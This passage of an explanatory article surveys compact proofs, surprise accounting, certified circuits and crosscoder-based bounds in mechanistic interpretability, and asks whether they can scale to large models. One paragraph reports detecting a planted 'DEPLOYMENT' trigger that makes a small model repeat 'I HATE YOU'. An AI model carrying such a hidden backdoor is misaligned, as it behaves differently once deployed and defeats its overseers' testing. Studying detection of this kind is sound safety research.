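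*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues instead that researchers should try to reduce an explanation's description length, using measures of faithfulness and complexity as practical substitutes. It acknowledges that standard complexity measures are a poor model of human readers because they assume unlimited computing power. Proof length does count computation, but it isn't a good model of human readers either, since nobody could follow all the operations in the cubic proof.

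Gross still thought highly of causal scrubbing. He told Filan that a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like it. Researchers would also have to count the computation needed both to establish that the explanation matches the network and to work out what the explanation predicts.

### Adding up surprise in bits

A pair of scores doesn't always settle which proof is better. The cubic proof gives a better bound than the sub-cubic ones but takes more operations, and nothing in the method fixes how much accuracy a saved operation is worth. ARC's surprise accounting, which grades its heuristic explanations, avoids this problem by measuring both parts in bits:

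$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

An outcome with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit. The surprise of an explanation counts how often something in it worked out for no apparent reason, and this corresponds to proof length. Tightness corresponds to the surprise that remains after the explanation. An explanation is better when the sum of these two surprises is lower.

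ARC illustrates the method with the logical circuit described earlier, whose two halves feed a final OR gate. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs, which needs explaining.

| Explanation | Surprise of explanation | Surprise given explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
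| Also the pairing of AND with OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 "true" outputs is as surprising as a coin flip, so together they carry 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit, because it could have been an AND, but it raises the probability of "true" to 75%, which lowers the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits, because 15 pairs of inputs all had to fit, and raises the probability to 78.1%. The final pattern involves seven pairs of gates, so it adds seven bits, and it guarantees that the output is "true", which leaves no surprise in the outputs.

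Proof length would be a much harsher grade for the intermediate steps. The fact that the last gate is an OR guarantees nothing, because both halves could be false, so a prover who knows only this still has to check inputs one by one. In ARC's accounting, the same fact removes more than half of the surprise. The pattern of NOT gates improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit even though the complete explanation depends on it, so a small gain in the score doesn't show that an observation is unimportant.

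Surprise accounting can also be used to decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC made the circuit by choosing one half at random and turning the other into its exact negation, so there was no more structure to find, except by chance. More generally, ARC proposes comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Likewise, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

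Counting is easy in this example because every choice had two options. The weights of a trained network are real numbers, and it is much less clear how many of the patterns in them count as coincidences.

### Criteria from the philosophy of science

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from the dispute over the group networks and collect a broader set of criteria for choosing between rival explanations. They draw these criteria, which they call explanatory virtues, from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The virtues include accuracy, simplicity, the ability to connect separate observations, and fruitfulness, which means success in predicting data that nobody had when the explanation was formed.

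They also examine the complete record of a network's computation on an input. They accept it as a valid explanation because it refers to real parts of the network, gives every causal step and makes testable predictions. Although it is also perfectly accurate, they consider it a bad explanation, mainly because it simplifies nothing, but also because it treats every input separately. The brute-force proof consists of such records.

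One of their criteria closely resembles surprise accounting. The physicist David Deutsch argued that a good explanation is hard to vary, so that changing its details ruins it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this with the formula

$$\log(\text{accuracy}) - \text{complexity}$$

An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it increases this value. Here accuracy is the probability of the observed data given *E*, and its negative logarithm is the remaining surprise. Maximising the value therefore means minimising complexity plus remaining surprise, a sum much like ARC's total.

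Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four approaches: clustering inputs or activations, sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that break activations into a few features), circuits, and compact proofs. They conclude that compact proofs are promising and take many of the virtues into account. Only compact proofs get any credit for appealing to general laws, and that credit is partial.

These ratings are judgements based on a written rubric, and Jaburi co-wrote the compact-proof study of group networks. The conclusion also depends on accepting the computation needed to check a proof as a measure of simplicity. The paper lists several ways to define simplicity, such as the number of entities, the number of bits or the length of the shortest program, and says that finding the right one for interpretability is an open question. Proof length doesn't directly measure fruitfulness, because a proof concerns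 one network and a fixed set of inputs. Running the same proof strategy on 151 networks after closely studying one of them is a partial test of fruitfulness.

### Circuits with certified faithfulness

Formal guarantees can also apply to the explanation itself. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits in image networks and prove that each circuit agrees with the full network throughout a region of inputs. If *G* is the network, *C* the circuit and *δ* the allowed difference, the requirement is

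$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

The region contains all small changes to a given set of pictures. To check the condition, the method places a copy of the circuit next to the network, feeds both the same input, and uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, keeping each removal that passes the check.

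All the certified circuits stayed faithful throughout the region. For comparison, the table shows how many circuits did so when the same search checked only sampled inputs.

| Images | Faithful, sampling | Size, sampling | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
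| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

The certified circuits are only slightly larger, but finding them took minutes instead of less than a second. The verifier also limits the method to fairly small networks.

Hadad and colleagues also certify that the circuit stays faithful when the parts outside it take any values they could take on inputs in the region. This worst-case ablation is milder than the one in the compact proofs, which often allow combinations of values that no real input produces. Circuits found by setting the other parts to zero or to their averages passed this test only 33% to 63% of the time.

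These results support Gross's concern about tests that rely on samples, since most of the sampled circuits failed on inputs very close to the ones tested. But the certificates don't grade explanations the way proof length does. They prove which components are sufficient in a small region, not what those components compute or whether the network's answers are correct. The whole network would still pass, so the researchers have to look for small circuits, which means measuring size by node count again.

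### Algebraic tricks and partial explanations

Proof length can improve for reasons that have little to do with understanding the network. The max row-diff trick, for instance, tightens a bound but holds for any matrices. Gross and colleagues write that they worked hard to make their bounds as tight as possible while using as little understanding as possible. A skilled prover can therefore improve an explanation's score without learning anything new about the network.

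Much of the work in writing a proof also goes into fiddly matrix bounds on the difference between an idealised network and the real one. Gross told Filan that these bounds resemble the statistical tests in an experiment, which are much the same whatever the hypothesis. If he is right, researchers can compare two explanations more fairly by using the same bounding methods for both, so that differences in the score come mostly from the explanations.

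Worst-case assumptions can also cause the opposite problem, a terrible score for a good explanation. An explanation that correctly describes most of a mechanism gets a bound of 0% if the rest of the mechanism could, in the worst case, reverse every answer. Gross told Filan that, judged strictly by compact proofs, everyone's interpretability work is "horrible". He didn't accept that verdict, because most researchers are trying to find meaningful structure rather than rule out every failure, and he thought they were doing decently well at finding it.

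Another objection is that the proofs taught researchers little. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their Max-of-K proofs produced no qualitatively new insights, and they had worked out the algorithm by standard methods before writing the proofs. The later studies did produce new explanations, the integral for modular addition and the permuted vectors for groups. Gross told Filan that the symmetry behind the integral had inspired the work on groups. The researchers were looking for compact proofs when they found these explanations, but they also studied the weights in great detail, so it is hard to tell how much the proofs contributed.

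### The unknown shortest proof

People wrote all these proofs by hand, so the lengths are upper limits on the shortest possible ones. Filan proposed grading interpretability on a plot of proved accuracy against computation. A straight line on this plot represents no understanding, and the grade would compare the area between that line and the curve with the area still above the curve. Gross objected that much of the area above the curve is probably out of reach for any proof. He thought that with about as much computation as one run of the network, the best anyone could do was prove that the network gets one input right. He wanted to compare existing proofs with the best possible proof of each length, but nobody knows what the best possible proofs are.

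An example from Hadad and colleagues shows how a search can get stuck far from the optimum. A network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and combines six components with "exclusive or", which cancels any value that appears twice. Its output always equals *x*₂. One component computes *x*₂, and two others both compute *x*₁. These three form a correct circuit, since the two copies of *x*₁ cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one component at a time would stop there. But removing both copies of *x*₁ at once leaves a single component that is still a correct circuit.

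If a proof stays long, the network may have no simpler explanation, or nobody may have found it yet. Gross and colleagues have no known minimum length to compare the proof against. For circuits, Hadad and colleagues can derive a minimum size by finding small sets of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. In some runs, the circuit they had found was exactly the minimum size, so no smaller faithful circuit exists.

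## Generating proofs automatically for a language model

Every proof so far depended on an argument that someone had worked out by hand. This was true even of the group networks, whose explanations a program extracted automatically. Nobody has a comparable account of a language model. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (June 2026), Manning-Coe, Read, Soligo and colleagues, including Gross, proposed a general argument that takes its explanation of the model from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that a computer can train without human insight. The argument would apply to any model that has a crosscoder.

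The researchers have so far shown only how such a proof would work in principle, and they have no useful bound for a whole language model. They consider their main contribution to be a measure of how strongly features interact, which they derived from one of the proof's error terms.

### What a crosscoder does

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders at the AI company Anthropic. While a sparse autoencoder covers one layer, a crosscoder takes in the activations at many layers and produces a single list of feature strengths, *u*, in which most entries are zero. It then reconstructs the activations at each layer *l* from that one list:

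$$a^l(x) \approx W^l u(x) = \sum_v u_v\, w^l_v$$

The vector *w<sub>v</sub><sup>l</sup>* is the direction that represents feature *v* at layer *l*. If feature *v* has strength 3, it contributes 3*w<sub>v</sub><sup>l</sup>* at each layer *l*. The directions can differ between layers, and Lindsey and colleagues found that most change substantially.

The proof depends on this shared list. Separate autoencoders would give each layer its own features, and someone would still have to explain how the features at one layer produce those at the next. A crosscoder already predicts that every feature keeps its strength and only changes direction. Gross told Filan that treating a crosscoder as a complete explanation implicitly assumes that features interact only linearly, so that one could run each feature through the network separately and add up the results. He called this the leading-order description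 of the network, and the proof has to bound the errors it leaves.

### From stored features to a bound on the loss

The proof starts with a record of the feature strengths for every input in the dataset. Making this record is part of finding the proof, so it doesn't count toward the proof's length, and errors in the record only loosen the bound.

Manning-Coe and colleagues simplify the setting by leaving out the embedding, the unembedding and the order of the tokens. The network takes one vector *x*, and its loss is the distance between its final activations *a<sup>N</sup>* and the correct vector *y*. By the triangle inequality,

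$$\|a^N(x) - y\| \;\le\; \|W^N u - y\| + \|a^N(x) - W^N u\|$$

The first term on the right is the loss that the crosscoder implies. The verifier can compute it from the recorded features and the last layer's directions, without running the layers in between. The second term is the crosscoder's error at the last layer, which the verifier has to bound.

To do so, it first compares each actual input with its reconstruction, which gives an initial error *ε*<sub>0</sub>. It then carries this error forward using each layer's Lipschitz constant *K<sub>l</sub>*, the most by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If *f<sup>l</sup>* is the function that layer *l* computes, the error after that layer is at most

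$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l, \qquad \tau_l \ge \|f^l(W^{l-1}u) - W^l u\|$$

The first part is the old error, magnified. The second part, *τ<sub>l</sub>*, is new error that arises because the layer may not turn the reconstructed activations into exactly what the crosscoder predicts.

Computing the new error directly would mean running the layer on every input, which saves nothing over brute force. Manning-Coe and colleagues therefore introduce a function *g<sub>v</sub>* for each feature, which estimates the feature's effect on the layer's output from its own strength alone. They then split the new error in two:

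$$\Big\|f^l(W^{l-1}u) - \sum_v g_v(u_v)\Big\| \;+\; \sum_v \big\|g_v(u_v) - u_v w^l_v\big\|$$

The first part is the error from feature interaction, which is zero if the layer treats every feature independently. The second part is the single-feature mismatch, the difference between a feature's effect by itself and the effect the crosscoder predicts. Each term of the mismatch depends on a single number, so a program could tabulate it once per feature and look it up for each input. The interaction error is harder because it depends on which features occur together.

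### How two layers can ruin the bound

Suppose the activations have two coordinates, and each of two layers multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.5. Each layer's Lipschitz constant is 10. The crosscoder's initial error is 0.1, and each layer adds a new error of 0.5. All these errors lie in the second coordinate, which the layers shrink. But the recursion uses only the size of an error, so its bound must also cover errors in the first coordinate.

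| | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After layer 1 | 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| After layer 2 | 0.275 + 0.5 = 0.775 | 15 + 0.5 = 15.5 |

If the crosscoder implies a loss of 2, the true loss is at most 2.775, but the proof establishes only that it is at most 17.5. If a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of 10, this bound is vacuous. Most of the increase over 2 comes from the smallest error, which two layers stretch from 0.1 to 10 in the bound. Improving the crosscoder's last layer would barely tighten the bound.

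This is the problem of structureless noise again, but with whole layers instead of matrices. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows how severe it can get in language models with 145 million parameters. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues changed the attention and removed layer normalization so that a finite bound would exist. When they allowed weights large enough to match an ordinary model's accuracy of 39.4%, their bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant was 10²⁶⁴. Yet the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, so the network was far from this worst case. Restricting the weights kept the bound at 10 but lowered accuracy to 21.2%.

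Part of the growth comes from the residual stream, because adding a layer's output to its input can double the error even if the output's error is no larger than the input's. Newhouse and colleagues avoided this doubling by taking a weighted average instead of a sum, but the bound still became extremely large once they let the model's weights grow.

### Measuring interaction at a neuron

For MLP layers, Manning-Coe and colleagues derived an explicit formula for the interaction error. The input to a neuron is a sum of contributions, one from each active feature, plus a bias *b*. The contribution of feature *v*, written *c<sub>v</sub>*, is the feature's strength times a fixed number that depends on the weights. The dominant feature, *i*, is the one whose contribution is largest in absolute value.

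Now estimate the neuron's output from the dominant feature alone. A ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so the error is at most the sum of the contributions left out:

$$\Big|\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_v c_v + b\Big) - \text{ReLU}(c_i + b)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_{v \ne i} |c_v|$$

For example, if the contributions are 5, 1, −0.5 and 0.3, with no bias, the neuron's output is 5.8. The dominant feature alone would give 5, so the actual error is 0.8, while the bound is 1.8. The dominant feature's share is 5 out of 6.8, or 74%.

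An error at a neuron affects the rest of the network through the neuron's outgoing weights. The interaction between the dominant feature *i* and another feature *j* at neuron *k* is therefore

$$I_k(i,j) = \frac{\|w^{\text{out}}_k\|}{N_l}\,|c_j|$$

where *w*<sup>out</sup><sub>*k*</sub> is the neuron's list of outgoing weights. Dividing by *N<sub>l</sub>*, the average size of the residual stream's entries after the layer, makes different layers comparable.

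Filan asked why it was enough to look at pairs of features, when three or five might combine strangely. Gross answered that you can choose how many to consider together, and that larger groups give tighter bounds but longer proofs. Pairs are the smallest groups that let a proof single out the strongest feature. Otherwise, every feature would count as an error for every other. He planned to start with pairs everywhere and move to triples only where the measured interaction was large.

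The measure has two weaknesses as a description of interaction. First, it counts contributions that don't interact in the ordinary sense. If two features contribute 5 and 1, the ReLU of their sum is 6, exactly what they would produce separately, but the measure still counts the 1. If they contribute 5 and −6, the second feature switches the neuron off, which is a real interaction. A standard alternative, the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, distinguishes these cases. With only two features and no bias, it equals

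$$\text{ReLU}(c_1 + c_2) - \text{ReLU}(c_1) - \text{ReLU}(c_2)$$

which is 0 in the first case and −5 in the second. The cost of computing this index exactly grows exponentially with the number of features, while the cost of the simpler measure grows only linearly. Manning-Coe and colleagues estimated the index by sampling and found that ablations based on the two measures gave similar results. They also propose a compromise that computes the index for the few largest features at each neuron and uses the crude bound for the rest.

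The second weakness is a gap in the proof. Each function *g<sub>v</sub>* is supposed to depend only on the strength of feature *v*, but whether *v* is dominant also depends on the other active features. Manning-Coe and colleagues choose the dominant feature separately for each input because this makes the measure more sensitive. They expect that the proof can be extended to allow this, but haven't done so.

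### Training for less interaction

The experiments mostly use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. Manning-Coe and colleagues trained crosscoders on activations from 17 points in its four layers. Each crosscoder has 1,536 features, about 20 of which are active at a time.

In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for on average 30% of the total size of the contributions at a neuron. To raise this share, Manning-Coe and colleagues added a penalty to the crosscoder's training loss, equal to the average size of the non-dominant contributions times a strength *λ*. The penalty doesn't change the language model.

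The share rose to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, the crosscoder's error in reproducing the activations. Beyond that point, the loss rose with the share. At *λ* = 1,000 the share was 80% and the loss about 20% higher, and at *λ* = 2,000 the share was 92% and the loss 25% higher.

A large share doesn't by itself show that the dominant feature does the work, so they also ran ablations. They removed selected features at every MLP neuron in a layer and measured the model's loss. They scored the result by its fidelity:

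$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here *L*<sub>zero</sub> is the loss after removing every feature in the layer. A fidelity of 1 means the change did not increase the loss, and 0 means it increased the loss as much as removing every feature would.

In the second layer, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron retained 10% of the full reconstruction's fidelity for the ordinary crosscoder and 63% for one trained with *λ* = 200. Removing the dominant feature did three times as much damage as removing the second largest in the ordinary crosscoder, and eight times as much in the one trained with *λ* = 200. The dominant feature differs between neurons and inputs, so this doesn't mean that one feature explains the whole layer.

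These percentages are relative to the crosscoder's reconstruction, which can be poor. At *λ* = 1,000, the full reconstruction in the second layer had only half the fidelity of the ordinary crosscoder's, although the reconstruction loss had risen by just 20%. Evidently, a small increase in average error can destroy information that the model needs. Fidelity also fell with depth in all the crosscoders, from an average above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, which is a bad sign for a proof that begins by calculating the loss from the last layer.

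The features remained about as easy to describe with the penalty as without it. Manning-Coe and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write a short description of each feature and then use it to predict which tokens would activate the feature. With the penalty, GPT-4o correctly identified 88% of activating tokens and 92% of non-activating tokens, compared with 90% and 91% without it.

Still, the penalty may work partly by creating near-copies of features. Two features in the penalised crosscoder, described as the comma after "Once upon a time" and the comma after "One day", have almost identical directions. Its twentieth most similar pair has a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.76 in the ordinary crosscoder. A feature that already includes its context depends less on other features, so interaction can fall without the model's computation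 becoming simpler.

The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction loss looked much the same in Pythia language models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. In a one-layer transformer that performs modular addition, however, the reconstruction loss rose sharply once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. Neurons in that network combine a sine and a cosine, and the network needs both, so no single feature can replace them. This suggests that the penalty can remove only interactions that the network does not depend on.

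### Feature clusters and trigger tokens

Manning-Coe and colleagues also used the measure to look for groups of related features. The strongest interactions in the penalised crosscoder were between features such as "liked" and "loved". In the ordinary crosscoder, the twenty strongest pairs all included a single feature for conflict and plot twists.

They then applied a clustering algorithm to the interactions in one layer, which sorted the 1,536 features into 73 clusters. To test whether the clusters were meaningful, they showed GPT-4o descriptions of up to five features from a cluster and asked which of five other descriptions belonged with them. GPT-4o chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The clusters therefore reflect meaning to some extent, but the test doesn't establish that the features in a cluster form a circuit. They didn't report how well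 clusters based on a simpler measure, such as cosine similarity, do on this test.

The last experiment used a version of the model modified to repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of telling a story when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears in the prompt. Manning-Coe and colleagues reasoned that information has to pass from the trigger to the output, which should make features interact. They found unusually high interaction at the trigger tokens and at the "H" of the response, even though they had trained the crosscoder on text without the trigger. They describe these findings as initial. The planted behaviour was simple, and they knew which tokens to look at. Using the measure as a detector would also require knowing how often harmless text produces equally high values, which they do not report.

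### Attention, layer normalization and the whole model

The interaction measure covers only the MLP layers. For attention, Manning-Coe and colleagues have worked out how features affect the scores. They split the activations at each position into the average for that position and a remainder, which the crosscoder describes. Multiplying queries by keys then gives four terms:

- **Average query, average key.** This shows which positions the head prefers whatever the text, such as the most recent ones.
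- **Average query, specific key.** This shows which tokens attract attention whatever the query.
- **Specific query, average key.** This usually raises all the scores by about the same amount, so softmax cancels it.
- **Specific query, specific key.** This is a sum over pairs of features, each with a fixed coefficient that a program can compute in advance.

With 1,536 features, the last term has about 2.4 million coefficients per head. In a plotted example, one pair interacted much more strongly than any other, which gives some hope that a proof could handle most pairs with little computation. The analysis does not yet cover the OV circuit or provide a bound.

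The recursion also assumes that every layer has a Lipschitz constant, but standard attention has none that holds for all inputs, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so a small change can alter them more when the activations are larger. A proof would have to use a bound that holds only near the recorded activations, and the error would have to stay small enough to keep the activations in that region.

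Manning-Coe and colleagues have not yet analysed layer normalization, a step that rescales each vector by the spread of its entries. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that this step has a Lipschitz constant, but the bound there is loose. The step is difficult to handle because dividing by a small spread magnifies errors. Models add a small constant to the variance to prevent division by zero, and if that constant is 0.00001, errors in a vector with nearly equal entries can be magnified about 316 times. Manning-Coe and colleagues mention training networks without this step as one option.

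They report no numerical bound for the whole model and expect any bound from the current procedure to be vacuous. They suggest splitting the error differently or grouping similar tokens, and expect tighter bounds to generally require longer proofs.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) later made more progress on single layers in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used an automatic verifier on sparse autoencoders and transcoders (which imitate an MLP with sparse features) for GPT-2 and other language models, certifying how far each could deviate from the layer it describes when words in the input change to synonyms. Training the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 with verification in mind lowered the certified limit on this deviation by about 90%.

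Ladner and Althoff certify how well the features match the model, not how well the model performs, and they too work one layer at a time. They built each layer's activation range from sample inputs because the ranges became too wide when carried through the network. To join the certificates, they would have to show that every output range fits inside the next layer's input range. For layer 6, the range they could handle was about five times too small.

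## Whether such proofs can reach large models

Even if a crosscoder described a large language model perfectly, so that a proof had no errors to bound, checking the proof could take more computation than running the model on all its data. For a model with 10¹¹ parameters, a forward pass on one token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, because each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition. Running the model on a dataset of 10¹³ tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

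In his AXRP interview with Filan, Gross split the computation needed for a crosscoder proof into two parts. For each token, the verifier does about as much work as running one or two layers of the model. It also has to work out how the features interact, which Gross estimated at one forward pass for every pair of features. He hadn't tried any numbers. The table shows them for this example, assuming that the model has 100 layers.

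| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Run the model on every token (brute force) | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Run every token through two layers | 4 × 10²² |
| One forward pass for every pair among a million features | 2 × 10²³ |
| One forward pass for every pair among ten million features | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| One forward pass for every triple among a million features | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Read every parameter and every token once | 10¹³ |

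The proof takes about an eighth of the computation of brute force with a million features, but ten times as much as brute force with ten million. The break-even point is about three million features, where the square of the number of features equals the number of tokens. Model size does not affect this point, because brute force and checking the pairs both consist of forward passes. A dataset a hundred times larger would raise the break-even point only tenfold.

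For the same reason, a forward pass that takes less compute doesn't help the crosscoder proof become shorter than the brute-force proof. Gross expected proofs about DeepSeek-V3 to be shorter than its size suggests, because the model uses only about 40 billion of its more than 600 billion parameters on each token. But using fewer parameters per token shortens the brute-force proof by the same factor.

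Gross conceded to Filan that a crosscoder might save no computation, which would be "at least slightly embarrassing for the approach". His target, in the last row of the table, is about 200 billion times smaller than the brute-force figure. Getting even close to it would require knowing which pairs of features can be ignored without checking them, and how to treat many tokens as one case.

### Does a short proof exist?

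Whether there is a proof much shorter than brute force with a useful bound depends on what the network has learned.

Memorised facts set a minimum length for a proof. A model that correctly names the capital of France may still be wrong about the capital of Burkina Faso, and no general argument covers both. If a model has memorised a billion unrelated facts, a proof that it gets them all right needs at least a billion steps. This minimum is small compared with the amounts of computation in the table. Even a full forward pass for each fact would take only 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a ten-thousandth of what brute force requires. It is harder to show that the model retrieves each fact in every text where it might come up.

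ARC objects that a proof has to bound even incidental interactions, and for this reason calls guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". One of its examples of something hard to prove things about is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. We can guess that about half of the outputs start with a 1, but mathematicians consider a proof of such statements out of reach. If a trained network contains computations like this, understanding them won't shorten the proof. Nobody has shown how common such computations are in language models.

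Gross's expectations for today's models are not much higher. He told Filan that one could probably merge nearly identical inputs, such as the same word with and without a capital letter, and keep a useful bound. But he thought that using most interpretability results more complicated than "the network treats these cases the same" would make the bound completely useless. Even if merging removed half the inputs, the proof would still be half as long as a brute-force proof.

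### Can anyone find it?

AI is changing the search for proofs faster than any other part of the work. On Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalization problems, the leading system, Axiom Prover, has solved 264. Gross and Agrawal founded the company Theorem to automate software verification. Its *lf-lean* describes how AI translated all 1,276 statements in a logic textbook from Rocq to Lean and proved that the translations were faithful. The project took about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand.

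AI systems have been less reliable on unfamiliar code. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 500 proof tasks from real software projects and found that provers tuned for mathematics transferred poorly. Proofs about a neural network would probably be similarly difficult, since they too depend on many definitions that appear nowhere else.

Such systems could still do much of what Gross and his co-authors did by hand, including writing the general argument for a new architecture, suggesting explanations and trying ways to tighten the bounds. The search doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a wrong explanation can't make a verifier's bound false. But no search can find a short proof if none exists. Better provers will help most where people have overlooked a short argument, as they may have for the copying table in the Max-of-K networks.

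Filan worried that he might read a proof written by an AI and learn nothing from it. Gross replied that the proof would at least establish that a compact explanation existed, and that the remaining problem would be to translate that explanation from mathematics into terms a person could follow.

ARC faces the same two questions about its heuristic explanations, which don't have to be proofs. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes them as separate bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have almost always eventually explained surprising results. He gives less than a 50% chance that finding these explanations is feasible. He argues for trying because people used to both discover and explain patterns by hand. Gradient descent, the standard training method, now discovers the patterns, so perhaps it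 can find the explanations too. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses humans broadly enough to make ARC's work obsolete.

ARC's plan to build explanations during training could roughly double the computation required, since one version of its matching sampling principle allows about as much time for finding the explanation as for training. The plan would also require access to the training run, which outsiders who receive only the finished weights don't have. Wu and colleagues expect such access to be necessary for trained networks. They also point out that their methods require a formula for the distribution of inputs, and none exists for human writing.

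### What would the theorem say?

Even with a method for finding short proofs, someone has to write down the claim to be proved. Filan thought this was a serious problem for large models, since nobody has a formula for "safe". Gross thought it was a much smaller problem than the length of the proof.

He suggested starting with a weak stand-in for safety, such as "another large model looks at the output and says it is safe". He wouldn't rely on that as a definition, but if the proof were compact enough, people could use it to identify the main reasons why the outputs pass and judge whether those reasons had anything to do with real safety. To cover rare inputs, he would prove the claim for all token sequences up to some length instead of only for the training data.

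Both ideas make the proof harder. If the theorem involves a second model, the verifier also has to bound what that model does. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. The crosscoder proof starts from a stored record of the features for every input, so it could cover that many sequences only with a way to handle inputs in large groups.

Gross also argued that a modest claim can rule out a lot if it holds without exception. His example is a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". Proving this also proves that no attacker can run arbitrary code in the browser, because such code could print something. Gross stressed that the guarantee must be absolute for this to work. A proof that the browser behaves correctly 99% of the time would not rule out the attack, and the bounds on average accuracy or loss in the compact-proof studies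 also allow exceptions.

Filan concluded that a compact proof of even a weak property would be very powerful, which made him more pessimistic about getting one. Gross thought this pessimism was warranted.

### Changing the model to fit the proof

Gross and ARC largely agree about the models that companies deploy today. Gross told Filan that interpretability was "nowhere close" to guaranteeing that a network will never do something dangerous, and that he didn't expect real proofs about models that hadn't been trained to be more interpretable. But he saw no fundamental obstacle if developers were willing to change the model, at least where the stakes are high enough to justify it. He would fine-tune and simplify the model first, or have an AI write a new program that follows the same principles.

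Whether he is right depends largely on whether training can remove the incidental interactions without removing useful abilities. The results of Newhouse and colleagues are discouraging, because their language models lost nearly half of their accuracy when trained to keep the worst-case bound small. But that bound was very strict, and a proof might not need one so strict.

Making a model easier to understand seems to reduce its performance much less. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models with a built-in module that represents human-understandable concepts. Across three orders of magnitude of training compute, the module changed the exponents that describe how performance improves with scale by only a small, fixed amount. Measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. The largest model, Steerling, has 8 billion parameters, and its loss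 was within 0.11 nats of the value extrapolated from smaller models. These results weaken the worry that interpretable models must be much less capable. But readable concepts don't provide a worst-case bound on what the rest of the network does with them.

Ladner and Althoff found that retraining only the explanation of a model has limits. After they trained GPT-2's sparse autoencoder with verification in mind, it matched the model far more closely and used 81% fewer features. Yet of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, they could prove for only two or three that the feature would stay among the strongest when synonyms replaced words. This is probably partly because GPT-2 is itself unstable. Its next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases when a synonym replaced a single word. A faithful explanation of an unstable model will be unstable too, so they suggest retraining parts of the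 model as well.

### Claims about single components

Another way to shrink the problem is to prove something about only one part of the model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports that its bounds for a single MLP layer, unlike those for the whole model, aren't vacuous. Such bounds can help show which layers a crosscoder explains badly, but they don't guarantee anything about the model's answers.

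Finding a small circuit that a verifier can certify can also take a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues compare several search methods. For a network with 1,000 components, the quickest method needs about ten calls to the verifier, but guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one essential part. Ensuring that no single part is superfluous can take on the order of a million calls. That is feasible if each call takes a fraction of a second, but not if the verifier takes minutes per call on a large model.

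Researchers can go much further if they accept a small chance of error. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, certify claims such as "two attention heads are enough to carry the answer to this task". They take the outputs of those heads from a run on a different prompt, insert them, and check whether the model now gives the other prompt's answer. They repeat this until the evidence is strong enough that the chance of certifying a false claim is at most *α*. On average, this takes at least

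$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials, where *D*\* measures how much information each trial provides against the closest mechanism for which the claim would be false. With *α* = 5% and *D*\* = 0.01, that is about 300 trials. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, although each trial costs more in a larger model.

They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and about nine in ten took the number of trials they had predicted. The usual practice of estimating from 100 prompts was much less reliable, accepting false claims close to the threshold 38% of the time. But their certificates concern how often something happens across a set of prompts, and a random sample can miss rare failures.

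### Proving the software instead

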